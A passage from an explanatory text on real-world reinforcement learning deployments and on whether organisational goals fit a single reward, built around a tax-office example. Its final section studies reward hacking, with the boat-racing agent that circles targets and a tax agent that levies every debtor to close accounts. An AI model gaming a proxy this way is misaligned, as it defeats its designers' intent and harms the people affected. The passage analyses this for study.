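In nearly every row, the learner controls one narrow part of a system that the firm already ran. Meta, for example, never let an untrained learner bid, because a badly trained bidding policy could lose millions of dollars within hours. Instead, it varied the bids of its existing rule by about 5 per cent on a fraction of traffic for two weeks, and trained the learner offline on the records. Even this small variation reduced performance by half a per cent. Meta then copied the improved settings into the old rule and did not deploy the neural networks used in training.

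Tmall's stock ordering gives the learner the most control, and Rawat describes no veto over individual orders. The learner must still make its decisions in a form that staff can read. It sets a target for total stock, and the order is that target minus the stock already in the warehouse or on the way.

Several of the larger figures come from small or selective trials, such as those limited to five hotels or to newly listed products, and gains can shrink as a system spreads. Alibaba's bidding agent raised purchases per unit of cost by 35 per cent for ten advertisers with separate keywords. The same method achieved a gain of 6 per cent across a thousand competing advertisers, because each agent's bids raised the others' costs. Adding a reward for the advertisers' combined result brought the gain to the 13 per cent in the table. Tmall's stock-ordering pilot, on hand-picked products, cut the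 time goods spent in stock by 9.5 days. That was several times the later figure for the full rollout, although Alibaba also measured the two differently.

Rawat finds that reinforcement learning has been used in finance only in historical tests, and finds no use of it in healthcare or macroeconomic policy, although researchers have learned a well-known policy for treating sepsis from hospital records. In these fields, experiments on live decisions are expensive or dangerous, and results can take a long time. Nearly all the confirmed deployments belong to a handful of very large companies, which make so many decisions that a gain of a fraction of a per cent is worthwhile.

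### Cooling buildings

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, let an agent run the chillers at two sites, a group of buildings on a university campus and a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Chillers normally follow handwritten rules for turning equipment on and off and choosing its *setpoints*, which are target values such as the temperature of the chilled water. The agent took over these choices, while the existing low-level controllers still brought the equipment to each setpoint.

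Every five minutes, the agent went through the same steps:

1. It read 50 measurements, such as temperatures and water flow.
2. It generated 100,000 combinations of settings that the equipment permitted.
3. For each combination, it predicted the energy use and 24 other quantities that had to stay within limits.
4. It discarded any combination likely to breach a limit, leaving a margin for its own uncertainty.
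5. From the rest, it usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, and occasionally explored.

The reward was the negative of the energy used. The team used a fixed look-ahead period instead of a discount factor, partly because building managers find it easier to understand. The agent retrained every day on all the records so far.

In this case, the agent acted subject to a veto by another program, the building's management system. That system ran its own safety checks and could alter an action before it reached the equipment. If the agent found no safe action, control returned to the old rules.

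The team alternated the two controllers daily so that both faced similar weather. According to Rawat, they also ignored the first two hours after each switch and compared periods with similar outside temperatures and demand for cooling. Over about three months at each site, the agent used 9 per cent less energy than the old rules at one and 13 per cent less at the other, and it kept to the comfort limits about as well.

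The savings were larger in cool weather and when the equipment had spare capacity. Since neither test ran through the hottest or coldest part of the year, a full year's saving could be smaller. But engineers had recently tuned the old rules, so a plant with poorly tuned rules might have saved more.

Google's data centres are the more famous example, but Rawat does not count them as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source establishing what kind of controller they use. Luo and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, write that their core algorithm is similar to the one that cools the data centres. The data centres therefore probably used the same kind of learner, but this does not show how much energy it saved. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) notes a related gap: forecasting researchers seldom connect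 a model's accuracy to the energy it saves in practice.

### Matching drivers and passengers

A ride-hailing company that sends each passenger the nearest free driver ignores where the trip will leave the driver. Suppose a driver could take a fare of 12 to a quiet suburb, where she can expect to earn another 50 that day, or a fare of 10 to the airport, where she can expect another 60. The airport trip has the lower fare but is worth 8 more over the day. The 50 and the 60 are state values, which temporal-difference learning estimates.

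*Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes a system at the Chinese company DiDi that keeps a table with one such value per location and updates it as trips come in. Every two seconds, a conventional optimisation program, not the learner, pairs waiting passengers with free drivers to maximise the total score. A pair's score combines the fare, the change in location value and penalties such as a long drive to the pickup, all scaled by the chance that the trip goes ahead.

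The learner's output is therefore only advisory, but no person reviews a match before a driver receives it. Drivers can decline a match and passengers can cancel it, unlike debtors, who cannot decline a levy.

Testing such a system is difficult because all drivers in a city compete for the same passengers. If half of them followed the new system, they would change the results of the other half. DiDi instead switched each whole city between the old and new systems every three hours for two weeks. Across five cities, driver income rose by 1.3 per cent on average, ranging from a 2 per cent gain in one city to a 0.7 per cent loss in another. After a full launch, the company compared the market with a weighted combination of other cities and estimated an improvement of up to 5.3 per cent in its main measures. The 1.3 per cent estimate is better supported because the same cities ran both systems,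 though each system began its three hours with drivers wherever the other had left them.

*A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar design at the American company Lyft. The project began during the Covid-19 pandemic, when demand was so unstable that Lyft wanted values that would adjust in real time. After weeks of alternating tests in most of its markets, Lyft adopted the system globally in 2021. It estimates the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year. The size of such a gain depends heavily on the scale of the operation. In the tax office's example, a gain of 1 per cent on the 8,000 collected from 100 debtors would be only 80.

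### Testing travellers at the Greek border

The clearest case from a public authority is a much simpler system, a bandit called Eva that Greece used in the summer of 2020 to allocate Covid-19 tests to arriving travellers. Bastani and colleagues described it in *Nature* in 2021. It covered 40 border crossings, according to the review *Reinforcement learning for healthcare operations management*. Eva chose from a menu of options, deciding where a limited supply of tests should go.

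A bandit suits this task because testing one traveller has little effect on who arrives next. It still has to explore, because a few tests can make a region look safer than it is. Suppose 500 tests put the infection rate among travellers from one region at 2 per cent, while the only ten tests from another region have all come back negative. If the second region's true rate were 5 per cent, ten tests would all come back negative about 60 per cent of the time, so a bandit would keep testing some travellers from there.

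Exploring does less harm in testing travellers than in debt collection. A traveller who is probably healthy has to take a test, and the authority cannot use that test on somebody else.

The benefit of such a system is harder to measure than an energy bill because untested travellers left no results. Estimating how many infections a different allocation would have found requires a model of how common infection was in each group.

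*Reinforcement learning for healthcare operations management* identifies few studies that solved large problems in practice, and no lockdown or travel restriction that relied on reinforcement learning alone. Greece had let reinforcement learning decide how to use its tests, a much smaller decision than whether to close a border.

### A factory where the old rules won

*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) examines a case that looks much like the cooling trials but ended differently, at a research factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt in Germany. The factory's heating network has a boiler, two units that burn gas to produce heat and electricity, and a heat storage tank. Every three minutes, an agent chose one of three modes for each of these four components, which gave it 81 possible combinations.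 If the temperature left its permitted range, the old rule-based controller took over until it returned.

The agent learned in a simulator that engineers had calibrated with measurements from the factory. In 90 simulated days it beat the old rules on every measure except wear, but in three days at the real plant it did worse on everything except emissions.

| Measure | Rules, simulated | Agent, simulated | Rules, real | Agent, real |
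|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall from target temperature (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Average run before switching off (hours; longer means less wear) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ emissions (g per kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

The trial lasted only three days and the two controllers started from different conditions, so small differences, such as the one in cost, mean little. The shortfall in temperature is harder to dismiss because supplying enough heat was the network's main task.

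The agent had found an odd way to run the plant. It kept switching the heat store between charging and discharging and never used the second gas unit. This kept the system stable but made no use of changes in the price of electricity. Lademann and colleagues suggest three causes, all in the way the designers had set up the problem:

- The state contained no forecasts of prices or demand, so the agent could not plan for a cheap period.
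- The reward added money to temperature errors and wear, which have no natural price, and the weights may have given too little encouragement to long-term savings.
- The discount factor gave too little weight to later rewards. At three-minute steps, a day has 480 steps, so even a factor of 0.99 would reduce a saving one day away to less than 1 per cent of its value.

Each store also had only three temperature sensors, too few to show how much heat it held. In a two-day check, the simulator's energy totals were off by 5 to 6 per cent. Any change to the equipment or the electricity tariff could require revising the simulator and retraining the agent. Limiting each component to three modes made the real plant more stable, but it may also have excluded the best settings. Lademann and colleagues add that operators may distrust an agent whose behaviour differs so much from the rules they know,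 even when it performs well.

### Where language-model agents fit

Rawat's survey includes InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human preferences and made the default model for its business customers in 2022, but Rawat treats it as a different kind of evidence. Each training episode consisted of one request, one answer and one score, and the reinforcement learning ended before customers used the model. Rawat makes a similar distinction for AlphaChip, Google's program for laying out computer chips, because its designs go through ordinary hardware validation before anyone relies on them. Both cases show that reinforcement learning can help make a useful product, but neither involves an agent that runs an operation while learning from its results.

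An office agent built on a language model can sit anywhere on the scale, depending on the access its employer gives it. The tax office could let the agent read files and suggest the next step, or let it pick from a set of approved letters. The office could also have each letter the agent picks sent automatically after an hour unless a clerk stops it, or let the agent impose levies itself. The model's weights could be identical in all four cases. The evidence from cooling and dispatch does not apply easily to such an agent, because those systems trained on results from the operation they controlled, unlike a bought-in language model.

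### Do the shared features explain the success?

In each successful case, the organisation could measure the outcome, such as energy or income. Feedback came often, the organisation could usually correct a bad action soon afterwards, and in many cases an older system could take over. These conditions, rather than the algorithm, may have produced the gains.

The Darmstadt factory had all of them and still did worse with the agent, so they are not enough. They limited the damage, because the factory could fall back on its old rules and the measurements exposed the problem within days, but they could not give the agent a good policy. One important difference is that the agent in the cooling trials learned from the real plant's records and retrained daily, whereas the factory's agent learned from a simulator. But the equipment and the length of the trials also differed, and two cases cannot show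 which difference mattered.

Rawat's collection cannot settle the question either, because it includes only cases with documented guardrails and a measured effect. Firms also have little reason to publish failures, and an unknown number of well-instrumented projects may have failed like the one in Darmstadt.

Some evidence isolates the effect of the learning method. When YouTube relaxed a limit on how heavily its learner could weight unusual past choices and changed nothing else, watch time fell by half a per cent. For stock ordering, standard deep reinforcement learning often performs worse than specialised formulas from inventory theory. Alibaba built one of those formulas into its learner, which then needed far fewer rounds of tuning to beat a rival method. The details of the algorithm clearly matter, although part of the improvement came from older knowledge of the problem. A better test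 of the shared features would run several controllers, including one that does not learn, in the same plant with the same measurements and fallback.

The conditions still help the tax office decide where a trial would be safe. The timing of reminders meets them fairly well, because payments are easy to count, most arrive within weeks, and the office can return to its old schedule if the new one does badly. Levies also produce a measurable payment, but they are much harder to reverse. If the office takes money from a plumber by mistake, a refund won't bring back the customers he lost while it held his van.

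## Whether an organisation's purposes fit into a single reward

Most organisations that have used reinforcement learning could state success as one quantity, such as energy or revenue. A tax office, by contrast, has to collect what people owe, respect their dignity, treat like cases alike and leave some accounts alone. Before asking whether it has chosen a good reward, the office needs to know whether any single reward could express all of these aims.

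Sutton's 2004 *reward hypothesis* is that any goal or purpose can be understood as an attempt to make the total of some scalar reward, added up over time, as large as possible on average. A scalar is a single number.

### Five conditions on a goal

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) worked out which goals the hypothesis holds for. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between *histories*, which are sequences of observations and actions such as "early account, reminder, late account, levy". Because a debtor's response is uncertain, the preferences must rank *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over histories. A reward expresses the goal if it ranks all policies in the same order as the preferences.

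They proved that such a reward exists if and only if the preferences meet five conditions, or axioms:

- *Completeness.* Given any two lotteries, the office prefers one of them or is indifferent. It cannot have no view.
- *Transitivity.* If the office likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- *Independence.* If the office prefers A to B, it also prefers a coin toss between A and C to the same toss between B and C, whatever C is and however the coin is weighted.
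- *Continuity.* If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Temporal γ-indifference.* An event at the start of a history may shrink the differences between the things that can follow it, all by the same factor, but it cannot enlarge or reorder them.

The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory. They proved that anyone whose preferences meet these four conditions ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function u. Temporal γ-indifference is Bowling and colleagues' addition, and it lets the utility of a history break up into steps:

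> u(t · h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

Here t is the first step, which consists of an observation and an action, and h is the rest of the history. The reward r(t) depends only on that step, which makes it a *Markov* reward. The discount factor γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and may differ from step to step.

In this theorem, the preferences determine the discount factor as well as the reward. The best policy in the tax office's example switched from levying to reminding at γ = 0.55, so an engineer who lowers γ to make training more stable may give the agent a goal that nobody at the office has.

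### Duties that break the conditions

*Completeness* requires the office to rank revenue against dignity. A levy on a late account brings in 40 on average after costs, but it also reveals a worker's debts to their employer. If the office puts a price d on that humiliation, the agent will levy late accounts when d is below 40 and write them off when it is above. But the officials may not have a price. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) takes this objection from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who points out that a stick cannot simply be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect, such as length or mass.

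Having no view is different from being indifferent. If the officials thought a levy and a write-off equally good, one extra unit of revenue from the levy would make them prefer it. If they still cannot say which is better with the extra unit added, they were not indifferent, and their preferences are incomplete.

The office must still do something with each late account. If it levies all of them, it acts as though d were below 40. That is only a range, and another collector might act as though d were 60. A reward needs a definite figure, so the programmer will choose one if the managers don't.

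*Continuity* conflicts with absolute rules. Suppose the law protects certain accounts, and the office holds that no amount of revenue could justify levying one of them. It ranks collecting every other debt first, collecting nothing second, and levying a protected account last. Continuity implies that, at some probability of the levy, perhaps very small, a gamble between the first and last outcomes is as good as collecting nothing. An absolute rule allows no such probability, because any chance of the levy makes the gamble worse than collecting nothing.

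Taken literally, though, the rule would stop all levies, because records contain mistakes and any levy has some chance of falling on a protected account. Most offices probably mean a weaker rule, that nobody may levy an account recorded as protected and that staff must take reasonable care over the records.

*Independence* conflicts with a common idea of fairness. The economist Peter Diamond gave an example in which two people have equal claims to something only one can have. Suppose the tax office can afford one hardship write-off this year, Anna and Ben deserve it equally, and the office is indifferent between helping Anna and helping Ben. It could toss a fair coin to choose between them. By independence, replacing Anna with Ben on her side of the coin makes the toss neither better nor worse. Ben would then win either way, so the original toss is no better than simply picking Ben. Yet many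 people would find the toss fairer, because it gives Anna a chance. If helping either of them earns a reward of 10, the toss also earns 10, so an agent has no reason to prefer it.

A limit on averages also breaks independence. Suppose at most a quarter of all debtors may face a levy. A *constrained MDP* is an MDP with limits of this kind on one or more expected costs. With γ at 0.9, three policies for an account compare as follows:

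| After an unanswered reminder | Value per account | Debtors levied | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write off | 49 | 0% | Yes |
| Levy | 67 | 50% | No |
| Toss a coin between the two | 58 | 25% | Yes |

The office prefers writing off to levying, because levying breaks the limit. The independence axiom then implies that mixing in some levies is worse than only writing off, but the mixture is the best permitted policy. Bowling and colleagues give an abstract example with the same reversal, and another in which a limit violates the continuity axiom.

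*Temporal γ-indifference* conflicts with treating a repeated mistake as worse than the first. Suppose the office counts a wrongful levy as a harm of 200, and a second one against the same person as a harm of 500 because the office had been warned. After the first mistake, the difference between wrongly levying her and leaving her alone rises from 200 to 500. That would require a γ(t) of 2.5, but γ(t) can be at most 1.

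Raising the maximum would not help, because the factor multiplies everything that follows the first mistake. Future revenue would also count 2.5 times as much, so the agent would weigh money against harm exactly as before. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) study models with such multipliers in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*. The preferences in these models are *memoryless*, meaning the past never affects how the agent compares two futures, but the office wants its earlier mistake to affect that comparison.

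### Ways to keep a single reward

The office could put more history into the state. If each file records how many wrongful levies the person has already suffered, the reward for another can be −200 when the count is zero and −500 when it is one. The same method works for some attitudes to risk. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Someone who dislikes variation enough wants the agent to choose the reward it didn't receive first, so that the total is always 1. The agent can do that only if its state includes the first reward.

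Even without temporal γ-indifference, a reward always exists if the other four axioms hold. It is the change in utility that each step brings about:

> r(t; h) = u(h · t) − u(h)

This reward may depend on the entire history h. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that the best action may then also depend on the entire history. Bowling and colleagues add that an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute the reward. With three possible actions a month, there are about 282 billion possible sequences of actions for one account over two years, so an agent would hardly ever see the same history twice.

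In practice the office would have to pick out the few past facts that matter, and each one would add states. A counter of wrongful levies with the values none, one and several would triple the number of states. The counter would also lag behind events, because the office often learns that a levy was wrongful only after an appeal.

A similar change can accommodate Diamond's coin. If the history records the toss as a separate action, "Ben, after a toss" is a different outcome from "Ben", and the reward can favour the first without violating independence. The office must then define when claims are equal. Otherwise the agent could collect the extra reward by tossing coins between people with unequal claims.

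Another option is a very large penalty for breaking an absolute rule. It works well if the record is reliable. In the tax example, any penalty above 40 for levying an account marked as protected is enough to stop the agent from levying it, early or late. The reward still puts a price on the rule, but the agent's behaviour is what the office wanted. (The office could also remove the levy from the agent's options for such accounts.)

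When the record may be wrong, the size of the penalty determines how much risk the agent will take. With a penalty of K, the agent places a levy on a late account if the chance that the account is protected is below 40/K. That threshold is 4 per cent at K = 1,000 and one in 25,000 at K = 1,000,000. If one record in 10,000 is wrong, the larger penalty averages 100 per levy, so the agent never places one. A huge penalty can also make training erratic. Under REINFORCE, one penalty of a million changes the weights about as much as ten thousand successful reminders.

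The remaining option is to accept the axioms as requirements of a rational policy and give up any duty that conflicts with them. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh offer an argument for the independence axiom. Suppose a coin decides whether the office gets its choice of A or B, or gets C instead. The coin has already landed, but nobody has looked. If it landed on C, the office's choice makes no difference. Otherwise the office gets whichever of A or B it chose, and it prefers A. So it should choose A.

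Bowling and colleagues think that independence is easier to reject than a weaker principle, *sequential consistency*, under which what is best after some event does not depend on what might have happened instead. Limits on averages violate this principle. If the office seizes a woman's wages under the coin-toss policy, she could ask why it did not write off her debt. The office would answer by citing the coin and what might have happened to other debtors, not anything in her file. Diamond's coin raises a related difficulty. After Ben wins the toss, Anna can point out that the office considers her claim as good as his, and ask for another toss. The office has to reply that she had her chance, which means giving an outcome that never happened as a reason for its decision.

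These are good arguments against some of the things organisations do, but they do not show that all of an organisation's purposes fit into a single reward. Bowling and colleagues answer the objection that people often behave irrationally by distinguishing a person's goals from the behaviour that results from pursuing them. That explains a tax collector who makes inconsistent decisions when tired. But a legislature may have deliberately adopted a fair lottery or an absolute prohibition, and a tax office has no authority to drop either because it conflicts with a theorem about rewards.

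Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan would keep rewards, but they advise designers to know what the axioms rule out and to consider other ways of stating goals, such as constraints and logical formulas. They also note that the independence axiom rules out some attitudes to risk, citing the Allais paradox, in which many people value certainty in a way that no expected utility can reproduce.

### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

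An organisation may care more about conduct than outcomes. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the sequences of states and actions an agent might produce. The rankings may leave some pairs unranked. The paper proves that there are tasks of each kind that no Markov reward can express. One such task lets an agent on a grid move in any of four directions, as long as it always moves in the same one.

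Treating like cases alike has the same structure. Suppose the agent alternates between similar files from a northern and a southern district, and the office will accept reminders in both or levies in both, but not different treatment. A Markov reward gives each action in each district a score, and a policy's value is the sum of its two scores (with any discounting already included):

> consistent policies: (north remind + south remind) and (north levy + south levy)
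>
> inconsistent policies: (north remind + south levy) and (north levy + south remind)

Both lines contain the same four scores, so their totals are equal. The two consistent policies therefore cannot both beat the two inconsistent ones. In Bowling and colleagues' terms, the task violates temporal γ-indifference, because the better treatment in the south depends on what happened in the north. The office can record in the state how the other district's file was treated, or it can choose reminders for everybody and reward those. The second solution is simpler, but the office then makes the choice it had meant to leave to the agent.

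Another of Abel and colleagues' examples concerns a state that the agent never reaches. No reward can favour a policy for what it would do in that state, because the agent never earns anything there. Bowling and colleagues do not count this as a failure, since on their definition a goal cannot distinguish two policies that lead to the same histories. An auditor might disagree, because she could reasonably want a collector who would refuse an unlawful order even if nobody ever gives one.

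Tasks with no matching reward are not confined to a few contrived examples. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. These were random tasks in tiny environments, so the figures do not carry over to tax collection.

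They also provide an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They tested it on a grid with a fire in one square, where 35 per cent of moves slipped sideways. Q-learning with a reward from the algorithm quickly learned one of the two cautious routes the designers had specified. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned slightly different behaviour.

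The algorithm needs a complete description of the environment and a list of acceptable policies, and an office that had both would have little left for an agent to learn. Bowling and colleagues object to defining goals through behaviour for much the same reason, because the agent would only carry out a policy that somebody has already chosen. Abel and colleagues proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that suits them all. A tax office might therefore need different rewards for different regions, even if its purpose is the same everywhere.

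*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) points out that Abel and colleagues give counterexamples but no general test for which tasks a Markovian reward can express. It extends the question to tasks with several objectives, tasks that involve attitudes to risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what could happen as well as what does.

### The dispute over "Reward is enough"

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that intelligence and the abilities that go with it can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. A squirrel that tries to minimise hunger needs to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about the place. AlphaZero, a game-playing program rewarded only for the final result, discovered new opening sequences in Go. Sutton co-wrote the paper, but it distinguishes this claim from his reward hypothesis. The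 reward hypothesis is about whether rewards can express every goal, whereas this claim is about the abilities an agent would acquire in pursuing any one of them.

An office could accept the claim and still not know whether its purposes fit into a reward. Silver and colleagues suggest that many different rewards would lead to similar abilities, so the choice of reward may matter little to whether an agent becomes intelligent, but it matters a great deal to a debtor. An agent rewarded for collecting cash and one rewarded for closing debts without a levy might become equally good at reading files, but the plumber would keep his van only with the second.

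Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept that a single numerical reward can give rise to knowledge and imitation, but think that several conflicting objectives better explain social intelligence and sophisticated language. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, rejects the single-reward explanation for knowledge and imitation too. Vamplew and colleagues also object to an example from Silver and colleagues, in which an agent receives +1 for every round pebble it collects and might learn to use tools, persuade people to help and found a company to get more. They compare it to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about a machine that uses up the world's resources to make paperclips.

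Their main disagreement is about how to combine objectives. Silver and colleagues say that a scalar reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives, and they regard treating objectives separately as a specialised method that would not generalise. Vamplew and colleagues reply that a scalar reward is a list of rewards with one entry, so a method that works for lists of any length is more general.

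### Several rewards instead of one

A *multi-objective* agent receives a list of rewards, perhaps one for money and one for avoiding levies. The list is useful because a weighted sum can miss reasonable compromises. Suppose the tax office has three possible schemes for handling each group of 100 debtors, one of which gives every late debtor a hearing before any levy.

| Scheme | Net revenue | Debtors spared a levy |
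|---|---|---|
| Remind, then levy | 6,700 | 50 |
| Remind, hold a hearing, then levy some | 5,500 | 70 |
| Remind, then write off | 4,900 | 100 |

No scheme beats another on both counts. Let w be the value of sparing one debtor. The hearing scheme beats the levy scheme only if sparing 20 more people is worth more than the 1,200 it loses, so w must be above 60. It beats writing off the debts only if the extra 600 is worth more than sparing 30 more people, so w must be below 20. No value of w meets both conditions, so an agent maximising the weighted sum would never choose the hearings, however its designers set the weight.

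Vamplew and colleagues treat this as a basic limit of scalar rewards, but it depends on whether the office is willing to decide cases at random. If it wrote off 40 per cent of late accounts at random and levied the rest, it would net 5,980 and spare 70 people on average. Hearings spare the same number of people but net 480 less. The office would need another reason to prefer hearings, such as that they spare debtors with good excuses rather than debtors picked at random. It could add that reason to its objectives.

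They also cite *lexicographic* orderings, under which the office would compare the number of unlawful levies first and look at revenue only to break a tie. No scalar can represent such an ordering in general, although a large enough penalty can if there are only finitely many outcomes and no uncertainty. The difficulty returns when the agent has to weigh probabilities, as it did with the protected accounts.

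Vamplew and colleagues propose a cycle for using such agents. The agent first learns a set of policies that covers the possible trade-offs. Someone selects one of them, the agent carries it out, and an overseer reviews the results. If priorities have changed, the overseer can select another policy without retraining the agent. If an objective was missing, such as the effect of levies on debtors' children, the designers have to change the model.

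The trade-off remains, since the agent still follows one policy at a time and somebody has to pick it. But managers can compare schemes by revenue and by people levied instead of guessing what a weight of 19 will do. They are also the right people to choose. As Vamplew and colleagues observe about self-driving cars, the engineers are usually neither ethicists nor lawyers and may not be responsible for the system once it is in use. The agent has to learn more, however, because the set of policies can grow quickly with each added objective. As Bowling and colleagues point out, the extra expressive power also comes from relaxing the axioms. An office whose selection rule breaks independence or continuity therefore still has to answer the arguments for those axioms.

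### When the principals disagree

The theorem starts from one set of preferences, as though the agent had a single designer. A tax office has several *principals*, meaning people or bodies on whose behalf the agent acts. Each may have perfectly coherent preferences while the group does not. Suppose three departments rank the options for a late account:

| Department | First choice | Second | Third |
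|---|---|---|---|
| Collections, which wants money | Levy | Instalments | Write-off |
| Taxpayer support, which wants debtors to recover | Instalments | Write-off | Levy |
| Case management, which wants files closed quickly | Write-off | Levy | Instalments |

Two of the three prefer a levy to instalments, two prefer instalments to a write-off, and two prefer a write-off to a levy. The majority's preferences form a cycle, which violates transitivity, so no reward can express them.

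Adding up the departments' rewards avoids the circle, but the result depends on the units each department uses. Bowling and colleagues' theorem fixes a reward only up to a positive multiple, so doubling every number leaves the preferences unchanged. Suppose collections values a late levy at 40 and support values it at −30, while both value a write-off at 0. The sum for the levy is 10, so the agent levies. If support doubles its numbers, its value for the levy becomes −60, the sum becomes −20, and the agent writes the debt off. The axioms give no reason to favour either scale.

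Departments may also discount future rewards at different rates. If one uses a monthly discount factor of 0.5 and another uses 0.95, averaging their weights gives next month 72.5 per cent of this month's weight, but the month after that 79.5 per cent of next month's. No constant γ matches this, and a plan that looks best today may look wrong a month from now. The office could make the discount depend on how long an account has been open, but this would add another field to the state.

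Vamplew and colleagues think nobody can be expected to specify the right rewards in one go, because philosophers disagree about ethics, moral values vary between political parties and cultures, and priorities change. They therefore expect corrections. Their review cycle makes the rewards easier to change, but it leaves open who may change them and whose complaints should count.

In a public body, the chain of delegation partly determines whose priorities the reward should reflect. Debtors and other citizens influence the office's purpose through Parliament, and departments advise the head of the office without each having its priorities weighted in the reward. A reward learned from human judgements can bypass this chain. If the office trains a reward model on comparisons made by staff, and most of the volunteers come from collections, their priorities will get the most weight even though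 nobody has decided that they should.

The office can at least find out how much of the disagreement matters. Collections and support can both accept reminding debtors first, because it collects as much as levying everyone at once, costs less and requires fewer levies. Case management has to be persuaded, because unanswered reminders keep files open longer. The larger dispute is about the debtors who do not respond, and the head of the office, or Parliament, has to decide whether 40 is worth a levy.

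## What happens when the reward is only a proxy

After the head of the office has decided what the agent should pursue, somebody has to turn that decision into a number that a program can calculate from the records. The number is usually a *proxy*, something measurable that stands in for the goal. Sutton and Barto warn that agents can find unexpected ways to obtain reward, some of them undesirable or even dangerous. Because designers express their wishes only indirectly through the reward, they find out how closely the agent will fulfil them only once it has finished learning.

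The problem has been known since at least 1964, when Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, illustrated it with "The Monkey's Paw", a story about a charm that grants wishes exactly as people word them. In practice, designers often adjust a reward by trial and error. If somebody notices that the agent has learned the wrong thing, they change the reward and train it again.

### A reward for closing accounts

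Suppose the tax office wants to reduce its backlog, so a programmer gives the agent a reward of 1 for each account it closes. The discount factor is still 0.9. A levy closes an early account at once and is worth 1. A reminder closes half the accounts at once, and the agent can close the others one step later:

> value of a reminder = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.95

The agent therefore levies every debtor at first notice.

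| | Remind, then levy | Levy at once |
|---|---|---|
| Value in closures (the proxy) | 0.95 | 1 |
| Value in money | 67 | 60 |
| Levies per account | 0.5 | 1 |
| Accounts closed at the first step | 50% | 100% |
| Gross collections from 100 debtors | 8,000 | 8,000 |

The backlog is gone and collections are steady, but the office is spending more and levying twice as many people. A manager who saw only the last two rows would consider the agent a success.

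Every account eventually closes, so without discounting every policy would score exactly 1 and the agent would have no basis for choosing between them. With any discount factor γ below 1, even 0.999, levying at once scores highest. The discounting therefore makes the agent favour levies, although nobody at the office decided that it should.

In *reward hacking*, an agent scores well on the reward as written but fails to do what its designer wanted. OpenAI, for example, rewarded an agent for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and the agent circled a group of targets, collecting points, and never finished the race. Similarly, some universities have rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective and rise in the rankings.

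### Which proxies are safe

An organisation would like to know before training whether a proxy can mislead the agent. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal test. They call two rewards *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

> J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. The rewards are *unhackable* if no change of policy raises the expected return under the proxy while lowering the true return. Money and closures are hackable, because reminding ranks first by money and levying ranks first by closures.

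Their simplest example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable. If she rewards it only for the attic, the proxy ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, though she would prefer the reverse. Whether it is safe to ignore differences in value also depends on the case. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a reward of 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same reward ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, although they are worth only 2.5. Roughly, a designer can leave details out if all of them together matter less than any detail that remains.

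The robot either cleans a room or does not, but once an agent can act at random, almost no proxy is safe. Suppose the tax office stops discounting future rewards and gives the agent a reward of 1 for each account closed without a write-off.

| Policy | Value in money | Value of the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Remind, then levy | 69 | 1 |
| Levy at once | 60 | 1 |
| Remind, then write off | 49 | 0.5 |

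The proxy gives two of these three policies the same score but never reverses their order by money, so it is unhackable among them. A fourth policy is to remind everybody, levy a random 90 per cent of the late accounts and write off the rest. It is worth 67 in money and 0.95 on the proxy. Levying at once is worth less in money but scores higher on the proxy, so the proxy is hackable when the fourth policy is included.

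Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent can vary its action probabilities freely, even within a narrow range, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them values all policies equally. A policy's value is the sum of each action's reward multiplied by its discounted frequency. The agent can make small changes to these frequencies in many directions, so outside these two cases, some change will raise one return and lower the other. The result still holds if we consider only policies that score well on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones, such as those of an agent that explores occasionally.

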